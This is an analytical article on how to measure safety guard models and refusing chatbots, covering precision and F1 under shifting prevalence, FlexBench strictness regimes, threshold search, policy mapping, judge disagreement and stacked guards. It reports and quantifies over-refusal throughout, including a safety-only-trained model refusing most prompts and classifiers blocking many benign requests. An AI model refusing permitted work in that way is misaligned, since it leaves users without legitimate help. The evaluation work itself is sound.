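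This test is useful for a company that has to enforce Qwen's political policy, and NemoGuard is the wrong choice for that job. The test is much less useful as a measure of how well guards detect harm in Chinese, yet it makes up a third of the report's average for Chinese prompts. Qwen3Guard leads PolyGuard on that average by 85.1 to 68.4. Without the political test, the lead shrinks from 16.7 points to 4.9. If Qwen3Guard also has to use strict mode throughout, it falls slightly behind, at 78.0 to 78.5.

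### Conflicting policies or different prevalence

The Qwen team plots the precision and recall of several guard models as evidence that safety policies conflict. WildGuard fits the Aegis labels but looks too strict on the OpenAI Moderation dataset.

Some of that contrast would appear even if the two policies were identical. If the ambiguous items count as unsafe, about 66% of the Aegis test set is harmful, compared with 31% of OpenAI Moderation. A guard with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 15% on both would have a precision of 0.92 on Aegis and 0.73 on OpenAI Moderation. It would look stricter on OpenAI Moderation only because a larger share of its items are harmless.

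The team's F1 scores are better evidence of a conflict. Harmful items are rarer in OpenAI Moderation than in Aegis, so a guard with the same error rates on both datasets should have a lower F1 on OpenAI Moderation. WildGuard's F1 does drop, from 89.4 on Aegis to 72.1. But ShieldGemma 9B's rises from 70.3 to 82.1, so its error rates must be better on OpenAI Moderation.

Coverage probably explains part of this. *AEGIS2.0* notes that ShieldGemma covers only four categories of harm. In Zheng and colleagues' version of the Aegis test set, 232 of the 636 harmful items fall under criminal planning, a category that OpenAI's dataset lacks. ShieldGemma may fit OpenAI's categories better than Aegis's.

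### FlexBench and its three regimes

Benchmarks usually differ in topics, sources and annotators as well as in strictness, which makes the effect of strictness hard to isolate. Ding and colleagues built FlexBench to vary strictness while keeping the items the same. They took 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses from public datasets, and annotators assigned each to one of five severity tiers: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. The strict regime counts only benign items as safe, the moderate regime also allows low-severity items, and the loose regime allows everything up to moderate severity.

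For guards that give a score, Ding and colleagues chose a new threshold for each regime on separate validation data. If the guards differed from each regime only in strictness, the new thresholds should have corrected the difference. Yet Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell from 83.0 in the strict regime to 67.1 in the loose one. They conclude that existing guards are brittle when the definition of harm changes.

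Much of this drop comes from the design of the benchmark. Half of the items in each set are benign, and each of the other tiers contains an eighth. The harmful share falls from 50% under the strict regime to 37.5% under the moderate and 25% under the loose, which lowers F1 even if a guard's error rates stay the same. The table compares the published scores with those from flagging everything and from a hypothetical guard that misses 17% of harmful items and flags 17% of harmless ones in every regime.

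| F1 on prompts | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| Constant 17% error rates | 83.0 | 78.5 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

The guard with constant error rates loses 12 points of F1, about three-quarters of Qwen3Guard's 16-point drop. The exact share depends on Qwen3Guard's real error rates, which the paper doesn't report. Its F1 in the strict regime is also consistent with a TPR of 75% and an FPR of about 6%, or a TPR of 90% and an FPR of about 27%. If those rates stayed constant, F1 in the loose regime would be 78 or 67, respectively. The change in prevalence could therefore explain between a third and all of the drop.

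FlexGuard, Ding and colleagues' own guard, loses only six points. Since the harmful share halves for every guard, FlexGuard's error rates must have improved as the threshold for harm rose, so it seems to be better at separating serious harm from mild harm. Part of its advantage comes from training on severity scores assigned under the same rubric that the benchmark's annotators used, while the other guards were applying an unfamiliar policy.

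Qwen3Guard's F1 on responses is 79.5 in the loose regime, 81.2 in the moderate regime and only 69.2 in the strict regime. Prevalence can't explain the drop, because the harmful share is highest in the strict regime, where flagging everything already scores 66.7. Qwen3Guard apparently gives many low-severity responses about the same scores as benign ones, so lowering the threshold to catch low-severity responses also flags benign ones.

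### Thresholds that flag everything

Some of the other FlexBench scores probably don't measure how well the guards classify content. Ding and colleagues adjusted the thresholds of Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, which give token probabilities. Of the 18 resulting scores, three are 66.67 and one is 54.55, exactly what a guard would score by flagging everything in the strict and moderate regimes, respectively.

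WildGuard scores 54.55 on responses in the moderate regime, but 77.54 on the same items with its normal verdicts. A search for the threshold with the best F1 should have found one about as good as the default, so a 23-point loss suggests something went wrong in the search or in how the researchers extracted the scores. The drop lowers WildGuard's average on responses from 73.0 to 65.3.

On prompts in the strict regime, Llama Guard 3's F1 is 48.28 with its normal verdicts and 66.67 with the adjusted threshold, which flags every prompt. Flagging everything scores higher because the guard normally misses most low-severity items and half the test set counts as harmful. No operator would flag every prompt, so F1 was a poor target for choosing the threshold. A limit on the false positive rate would have ruled out that setting.

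A guard can score 66.67 without flagging everything, for example by flagging half of the harmful items and no harmless ones. WildGuard also gets exactly 66.67 on strict-regime responses with its normal verdicts, but its much higher scores in the other two regimes show that those verdicts were selective. Publishing the TPR and FPR would remove the ambiguity.

### Scoring only the shared categories

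Limiting a comparison to the categories that both guards and the test set cover is the fairest way to find out which guard is better at a task both attempt. Inan and colleagues decided against aligning categories this way because some categories have no counterpart and others have only an unclear one, which makes the mapping subjective.

The shared set can also be small, and it may change between versions of the same guard. Inan and colleagues' dataset has only 89 self-harm prompts, about 22 of which would be in the test portion. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that Llama Guard has since moved from six categories to the 13 hazards defined by MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks.

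The researcher still has to decide what to do with harmful items outside the shared categories. Leaving them out removes hard negatives, and counting them as harmless penalises a guard for flagging real harm. Leaving them out is usually better, provided the paper separately reports how many each guard caught. Otherwise a guard that misses all self-harm content could look as good as one that catches it.

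### Giving every guard the same policy

Some guards accept a policy as input, so a researcher can give them the one used to label the test data. When Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on OpenAI's dataset, its AUPRC was 0.837 with its own categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding descriptions and two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872, above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own service. These gains are modest but as large as many of the differences between rival guards.

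A policy in the prompt may work better for adding categories than for changing what counts as a violation within one. *AEGIS2.0* compared guards trained and tested with only a list of category names against guards that also had detailed rules about what each category allows. The detailed rules did not consistently improve performance. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the underlying model already recognises a hazard from its name. If so, a guard may apply the meaning of "harassment" it has already learned, even when the policy defines the term unusually.

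Other guards can't follow a new policy reliably. *DynaGuard* (2025) tested guards on policies written by users and repeated each test six times. WildGuard's F1 had a standard deviation of 18.6 points across runs, so a single run is almost useless for measuring how well it follows a custom policy. On every ordinary safety benchmark in the paper, its standard deviation was less than two points. DynaGuard's own 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained for custom policies, had a standard deviation of 0.9 points on them.

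Even guards designed to accept a policy as input have trouble with complicated ones. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark with three levels of difficulty, they were competitive only at the easiest level. Their performance collapsed when rules depended on one another or when the policy used an unfamiliar framework. *SafePyramid* tests guards with fixed categories or yes/no output separately, checking one rule at a time and then combining the answers. This is easier because the guard never has to process the whole policy, so results from the two procedures shouldn't be ranked together.

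Newer guards are improving. *AdaGuard* (September 2026) reports that its 8-billion-parameter model reached 88.4% accuracy on policies with 51 to 100 rules. The model identified the exact set of broken rules in 77.2% of cases, so in about 11% it gave the right verdict but the wrong list of rules. The paper adds that its tests don't show the model is consistently better than other guards, and the specialised DynaGuard model still has better overall safe/unsafe results on DynaGuard's own benchmark.

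The policy text can also differ between studies. *CourtGuard* (2026), which has language models debate whether a response breaks a written policy, condensed a 53-page MLCommons standard to five pages. Another summary of the same standard might be stricter or more lenient, so researchers should publish the exact text they gave each guard.

### Relabelling the test items

If a guard can't adopt the test's policy, annotators can relabel the test items under the policy the user cares about. FlexBench did this with items from existing datasets. Annotators checked labels suggested by a language model, which raised their speed from about 25 to 90 items an hour. At that rate, one pass through 2,000 items takes about 22 hours, which is practical for a company choosing a guard.

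The new labels will still be debatable. The language model's labels matched the human annotators' on only 70% of the FlexBench prompts and 63% of the responses. Annotators who start from a suggested label may also accept it in borderline cases, which would bias the test toward the model's labels. Having people label a few hundred items without suggestions would show how large that effect is.

Relabelling also gives an advantage to any guard whose developers wrote the new policy or trained on it, as with FlexGuard. This advantage is reasonable if the user wants that policy enforced, but it is weak evidence that the guard would do better under another one.

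### Reporting every defensible mapping

There is often no single right mapping, so researchers can report the results under each one that a reasonable user might choose. This sensitivity analysis takes little extra compute because the guards don't have to run again. Researchers only change which items count as harmful, reset each guard's threshold to the same FPR on the new set of harmless items, and recalculate the TPRs.

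The FlexBench regimes can serve as three such mappings. Comparing one guard's F1 across regimes is misleading because the harmful share changes, but within a regime that share is the same for every guard. On prompts, Qwen3Guard beats GPT-5 by 12 points in the strict regime but loses to it by two points in the moderate regime and four in the loose one. Which of them is the better moderator therefore depends on how severe content must be to count as harmful. On this benchmark, FlexGuard beats every other system in all three regimes.

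Three treatments of "Needs Caution" and two modes of Qwen3Guard already give six results for one guard on one dataset. Researchers can reduce this number by ruling out mappings that contradict the dataset's written guidelines, and they should do so before seeing any scores. If the same guard performs best under every remaining mapping, one table and a sentence saying so are enough. If the best guard changes, researchers should report which one performs best under each policy, because an average over mappings would describe a policy that nobody uses.

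## Comparing models that refuse

A refusing model gives no score to threshold, so it has only one operating point at its normal settings. Its FPR is its over-refusal rate, and its TPR is the share of harmful requests it declines. A model that declines 170 of 200 harmful requests and 48 of 800 harmless ones has a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 6%. These rates don't show how many harmful requests it would decline if it refused only 1% of harmless ones.

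### Six production models in August 2026

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 benchmark prompts once each to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as groundwork for an experiment on persuasion. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both classified it as one. The XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard prompts in the table are harmless, and the HarmBench prompts are harmful.

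| Model | XSTest, refused | OR-Bench-Hard, refused | HarmBench, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, written refusals only | 0.4% | 6.2% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, with classifier blocks | 1.6% | 23.6% | 94.2% |

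The last two rows describe the same product. Anthropic runs a separate classifier that can stop a request before or during the answer, and it accounts for almost three-quarters of Opus 5's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard. Opus 5 is the most lenient of the six when judged only by what the model writes. With the classifier, it matches GPT-5 mini on HarmBench, stopping 180 of the 191 prompts, and over-refuses slightly less on OR-Bench-Hard.

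Gemini 3 Flash appears to dominate GPT-5.6 Sol, but this result is uncertain because OpenAI's own filters stopped another 146 of Sol's 7,664 prompts, which the table leaves out. If many of those were HarmBench prompts, Sol's true catch rate is a good deal higher than the table shows.

XSTest hardly separates these models any more, since each gives written refusals to between one and seven of 250 prompts. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates fresh test prompts, found that its over-refusal ranking agreed fairly well with OR-Bench's (Kendall rank correlation 0.60) but not at all with XSTest's (−0.16). A low over-refusal rate on XSTest is therefore weak evidence that a current model rarely over-refuses.

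### What counts as a refusal

Papers differ in how they count the many replies that fall between a plain refusal and a full answer. Under Jordan's rubric, an answer with warnings attached still counts as compliance if the user gets the requested content. Offering a different task counts as a refusal, for example when the user asks for a fake review and gets marketing tips. The rubric labels a watered-down answer "partial" and a question back to the user "clarify", and neither adds to the refusal rate. OR-Bench sorts replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts both kinds of refusal as over-refusal. An evasive reply could therefore raise the over-refusal rate in one paper and leave it unchanged in another.

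How partial answers are counted can alone change the result substantially. *OPIUM* (2026), a paper on adjusting models' internal activations, tested its method on 318 harmless prompts. Its version of Qwen2.5 7B answered 61.3% of them in full and gave safe partial answers to another 33.0%. Its over-refusal rate is therefore 38.7% if partial answers count as refusals and 5.7% if they don't. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two rates are 59.0% and 45.9%. Qwen over-refuses less either way, but the gap is about 20 percentage points when partial answers count as refusals and 40 when they don't.

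A guard model can't measure over-refusal unless it has a separate label for refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a refusal of a harmless prompt is safe text, so Llama Guard 3 correctly labels it safe. That paper instead searches replies for standard refusal phrases. This works when models refuse in set wording, but it did badly on the models in Jordan's test. Over all prompts that reached the model, phrase matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the judges, and Opus 5's at 7.0%, compared with 11.5%. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers, and Opus 5 declines in conversational wording that the phrase list misses.

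Judge models make mistakes. Jordan had a person label 100 replies, mainly from the hard cases. The person agreed with the judges on 81 of the 89 replies where the judges agreed with each other. In seven of the eight disagreements, the judges labeled the reply a refusal or partial answer and the person labeled it an answer, so refusal rates from these judges are more likely to be slightly too high than too low.

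### Judges disagree more about harm

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested open models, mostly from 2023 to 2025, on four benchmarks. Two judge models sorted every reply into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. Across models and benchmarks, the two judges' measurements of over-refusal correlated at 0.990, but their measurements of harmful compliance correlated at only 0.356. On ToxiGen, a set of hateful prompts, one judge put Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other put it at 1.12%. The judges disagreed mostly about replies that hedge, help indirectly or open with a safety warning.

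One author also checked 50 XSTest replies by hand and agreed with one judge on 47 and the other on 41. The paper describes these as replies on which the judges disagreed, which can't be right, because the author can't have agreed with both judges on the same disputed reply. Both judges must have given the same label to at least 38 of the 50, so the check is weaker evidence about disputed replies than it seems.

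The XSTest rates in this paper also seem to have the wrong denominator. XSTest has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, but every published rate is a whole number of prompts out of 450. Llama 3 8B's over-refusal rate of 4.22% is 19 out of 450, which would be 7.6% of the safe prompts. DeepSeek-R1 7B's harmful compliance rate would rise from 12.4% to 28% of the unsafe prompts. Correcting the denominator wouldn't change the models' order, but the published rates aren't comparable with those in other papers.

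### Training Qwen3-4B to be safe

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows why a refusal rate and a safety rate can't stand in for each other. The Qwen team trained its small chat model Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning in two ways, using its guard to supply the reward. The safety-only reward was 1 if the guard judged both the model's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The mixed reward was a helpfulness score from another model, capped at −5 for a refusal and at −10 for unsafe content, so a useful safe answer beat a refusal. These are the results with written reasoning turned off:

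| Version | Safe, Qwen3-235B as judge | Safe, WildGuard as judge | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Safety-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Mixed reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

The Qwen team doesn't split its refusal rates, 96.6% and 5.3%, between the test set's 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones, so neither figure is an over-refusal rate. If the rates cover all 2,210 prompts, the safety-only model refused about 2,135 of them, including at least 134 (64%) of the benign ones. If they cover only the harmful prompts, they don't measure over-refusal.

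On either reading, the mixed-reward model refused at most 6% of the harmful prompts. Yet one judge rated 98.1% of its responses safe, so it must usually reply to a harmful prompt with something harmless, such as general information or a safer alternative. A comparison that counts only refusals would give it a TPR of at most 6% and rank it as nearly useless. The share of harmful requests that get a harmless response, which Anthropic reports for Opus 5, is a better measure for models like this one.

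However, that measure depends heavily on the judge. WildGuard labels 1.9% of the mixed-reward model's responses unsafe, while Qwen3-235B labels 13.5% unsafe. For the safety-only model the judges differ by just 0.3 points, presumably because a flat refusal is easy to recognise as safe. Switching from the safety-only reward to the mixed one therefore lowers measured safety by 2 points with WildGuard as the judge, or 13 with Qwen3-235B. The Qwen team left its own guard out of the evaluation to avoid favouring a model trained to satisfy that guard, but WildGuard is also a guard model and may make some of the same errors.

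The safety-only model refuses prompts that resemble the harmful ones it was trained on, but it doesn't refuse everything. Its scores on mathematics and science questions hardly changed, and its win rate on a general chat benchmark fell only from 9.5% to 8.5%. Neither version saw any benign prompts in this training.

### Do stricter models comply less?

If models differed only in strictness, those that refused more harmless prompts would also comply with fewer harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas report almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (−0.03) and conclude that the two are effectively independent. That conclusion depends largely on one Indian model, Airavata, which refuses 40.7% of harmless OR-Bench prompts but still complies with 11.7% of harmful ones. Without Airavata, their published OR-Bench figures give a correlation of about −0.38, a moderate trade-off that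 could still be due to chance because there are so few models.

*SSP-Bench* found a much stronger link, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between models' safety scores and their over-refusal rates. The Qwen 3.5 models, for example, scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the benign prompts. Both results can be correct because the two papers used different models and prompts. Differences in strictness create a trade-off between safety and over-refusal, but differences in how well models tell harmful prompts from benign ones hide it, and a correlation across models mixes the two.

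Models can differ greatly in how well they distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Al Hasan and Biswas's OR-Bench results, Qwen2.5 32B refused 0.17% of harmless prompts and complied with none of the harmful ones. Only two models refused fewer harmless prompts, and both complied with roughly 15% of harmful ones. Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts but complied with no fewer harmful ones than Qwen2.5 32B.

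### Getting a curve from a refusing model

One way to get a score is to send the same prompt several times and use the share of refusals. Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful prompt 70% of the time and a certain harmless one 10% of the time. With five samples each, the researcher can set the threshold anywhere from one refusal to five:

| Block the prompt if | Harmful prompt blocked | Harmless prompt blocked |
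|---|---|---|
| at least one of five replies is a refusal | 99.8% | 41% |
| at least three are | 84% | 0.9% |
| all five are | 17% | 0.001% |

In practice, models answer or refuse most prompts more consistently than this. Jordan took every harmless prompt that a model had refused and sent it four more times. Only 2% to 15% of these prompts, depending on the model, drew both refusals and answers. Those shares are rough, because they rise to between 22% and 34% if replies on which the judges split count as answers. Since most scores are zero or one, extra samples add few useful operating points. The method also evaluates a more expensive product than the one being sold, since a company would have to generate five replies to every request. It doesn't work at temperature zero, where the model gives the same reply each time.

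A developer who can train the model has a better option. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to begin every reply with one of two special tokens, one for refusals and one for answers. The probability of the refusal token serves as a score. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, the software inserts the token and the model normally goes on to refuse. Jain and colleagues tested this on CoCoNot, which has 1,000 requests that a model should decline, many for reasons unrelated to harm, and 379 similar ones that it should answer.

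With normal sampling, the model refused 99.5% of the unsafe requests and 13.3% of those it should have answered. Lowering the refusal threshold to 0.1 raised these rates to 100% and 22.8%. For safety alone, the 0.5-point gain doesn't justify the 9.5-point increase in wrong refusals. But the lower threshold also caught more of the other requests the model should decline, such as incomplete questions, so overall F1 barely changed (0.940 to 0.938). Using separate tokens for different kinds of refusal worked better. Lowering the threshold for just two of these kinds raised their refusal rates by 5 and 8 points, while refusals of requests the model should have answered rose from 11.6% to 11.9%.

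The curve describes the retrained model, not the original. Training with the token cut over-refusal from 18.2% to 13.3% before anyone set a threshold, so it changed more than strictness. The token also doesn't fully control the reply. The model still refused in 46 of 323 cases after the answer token, and answered in 29 of 1,048 cases after the refusal token. In another experiment, the false refusal rate didn't fall below about 35% at any threshold, because the model sometimes refused without using the token. Plotting only the token's probability would miss these cases, so a researcher should judge the actual replies at each threshold.

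Activation steering pushes a model towards refusal by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. Stronger steering makes the model stricter, but it can also make it answer fewer harmless prompts. In *OPIUM*, the standard refusal vector cut Qwen2.5 7B's harmful compliance from 32.5% to 14.1%, but its full answers to harmless prompts fell almost as much, from 56.3% to 38.4%. The paper's own method cut harmful compliance to 27.5% and raised full answers to 61.3%. Because both measures improved, this version of steering must help the model distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones as well as change its strictness.

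Anyone can change a model's system instructions, but it is hard to predict whether a change will make the model refuse more or less. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that telling small models they were working under legal authority made them refuse more, and it cites a similar result for explicit authorisation in cybersecurity. Because an instruction changes the context about who is asking and why, it can alter how prompts rank by likelihood of refusal, as well as shift the cut-off for refusing. Anthropic says that the safety instructions in its Claude app improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests compared with no system prompt. To tell whether the model had only become stricter, a researcher would need its over-refusal rates with and without those instructions.

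### Holding a guard to the model's false positives

Researchers can match a guard to a refusing model as they would to a three-label guard, by setting the guard's threshold so that it flags only as many harmless requests as the model refuses. For the model that refused 48 of 800 harmless requests, the threshold goes just above the guard's 49th-highest harmless score. If the guard then flags 180 of the 200 harmful requests, it catches more than the model, which refused 170, at the same FPR.

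*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) used this design to compare a classifier that screens protein sequences with five language models. The models had to allow, flag or refuse each of 200 sequences, of which 100 were benign and 100 were safe stand-ins for toxins. Four models raised at most one false alarm each. At the same limit, the classifier caught 63% of the stand-ins, while the best of the four models caught 38% of those it judged. The 63% is uncertain, with an interval from 45% to 98%, because there were only 100 benign sequences. The fifth model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, raised 12 false alarms, and the classifier caught every stand-in when allowed that many.

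The comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifier's rates cover all 200 test sequences, while several models answered only some of them and their rates leave out the rest. DeepSeek returned nothing for 65 sequences. It caught 78% of the stand-ins it judged, but only 54% of all the stand-ins if a missing answer lets the sequence through.

Refusals cause a bigger problem because they aren't random. On a larger set of 844 sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 declined to judge 76% of the toxin stand-ins and 7% of the benign sequences, so its result depends almost entirely on how refusals are counted. Ali and colleagues report the first two rows below, and the third follows from their counts.

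| A sequence that the model declines to judge is | Opus 4.8, TPR | Opus 4.8, FPR | Sonnet 5, TPR | Sonnet 5, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left out | 28.1% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 0% |
| counted as flagged | 83.0% | 8.0% | 83.2% | 37.6% |
| counted as allowed | 6.6% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Leaving refusals out is the hardest choice to defend, since it discards most of the harmful half of the test. The other two choices fit real systems. A refusal should count as a flag if it stops the request, as it does in a chatbot, and as a pass if the surrounding software blocks only on an explicit flag. Even with refusals counted as flags, the classifier did better than Opus 4.8, catching 98.8% of harmful sequences at the same FPR of 8.0%. Ali and colleagues say that a refusal is a response to the topic and doesn't show that the model recognised a hazard. They also record technical failures and missing answers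 separately from refusals, which any such comparison should do.

### A guard in front of a refusing model

When a product uses both, a request fails if either one blocks it. If the two systems' errors are independent, the combined rates are:

TPR = 1 − (1 − TPR of guard) × (1 − TPR of model)

FPR = 1 − (1 − FPR of guard) × (1 − FPR of model)

A model with a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 6% and a guard with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 2% would together reach a TPR of 95.5% and an FPR of 7.9% if their errors were independent. But errors are rarely independent, because some harmful prompts are obvious to every system and others are well disguised. Suppose half the harmful prompts are obvious and half are disguised, and the model and guard each catch 99% of the obvious ones and 50% of the disguised ones. Each then has a TPR of 74.5%, and if their errors were independent across all harmful prompts,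 the pair would catch 93.5%. The pair catches only 87.5%, even if their errors are independent within each half.

In the worst case, the guard catches no harmful prompts beyond those the model would have refused anyway, and all its false alarms fall on prompts the model would have answered. The guard then adds only over-refusals, even if its own TPR is high. The combined TPR is the model's TPR plus the share of harmful prompts that only the guard catches.

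The ranking of two guards can reverse when they are paired with a model that refuses some requests itself. Suppose the model declines 170 of 200 harmful requests. Guard A flags 160 of the 200, including 6 of the 30 the model misses. Guard B flags only 120, but these include 18 of the 30. A catches more on its own, but pairing the model with B stops 188 harmful requests, compared with 176 for A. If both guards add the same number of false alarms, B is the better choice for this model.

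Jordan's figures for Opus 5 show how hard it is to measure the classifier's contribution from outside Anthropic. The classifier blocked 66 of the 191 HarmBench prompts, and the model refused 114 of the other 125, or 91%. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what the model would have done with the 66. If it would have refused them at the same rate, the classifier added about 3 points to the TPR. Under the same assumption, the classifier added about 16 points of over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard. But its contribution on HarmBench could be anything from 0 to 35 points, depending on how many of the 66 the model would have refused. Anthropic could settle this by running the model without the classifier on the same prompts.

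### Refusal rates in real use

A product's refusal rate in ordinary use is usually far lower than its rate on OR-Bench-Hard. Anthropic's launch figure for Claude Fable 5, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, counts a session as affected if at least one request triggers the switch to the weaker model. If each session had ten requests and the triggers were independent, 5% of sessions being affected would mean that about 0.5% of requests triggered the switch.

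Outside testers saw much higher rates on the same product. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI, a company that tests models, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and the evaluators of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported them on about 35% of tasks. Testers also differed in how they scored the affected items. Artificial Analysis counted the weaker model's answers as Fable 5's, while Vals AI published two scores, one that did the same and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

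These refusals come mostly from the classifiers. Anthropic reports that the model itself very rarely over-refuses on topics that its usage policy covers. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks. It says the safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Whether users can see the safeguards can also affect how strict they are. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes Anthropic as saying that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while.

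Anthropic could estimate an FPR from the session figure by having people read a random sample of the affected sessions. If nine in ten were harmless, a 5% trigger rate would mean an FPR of about 4.5%, since nearly all sessions are harmless. Estimating the TPR is much harder, because reviewers would have to find the rare harmful sessions among the 95% that triggered nothing.
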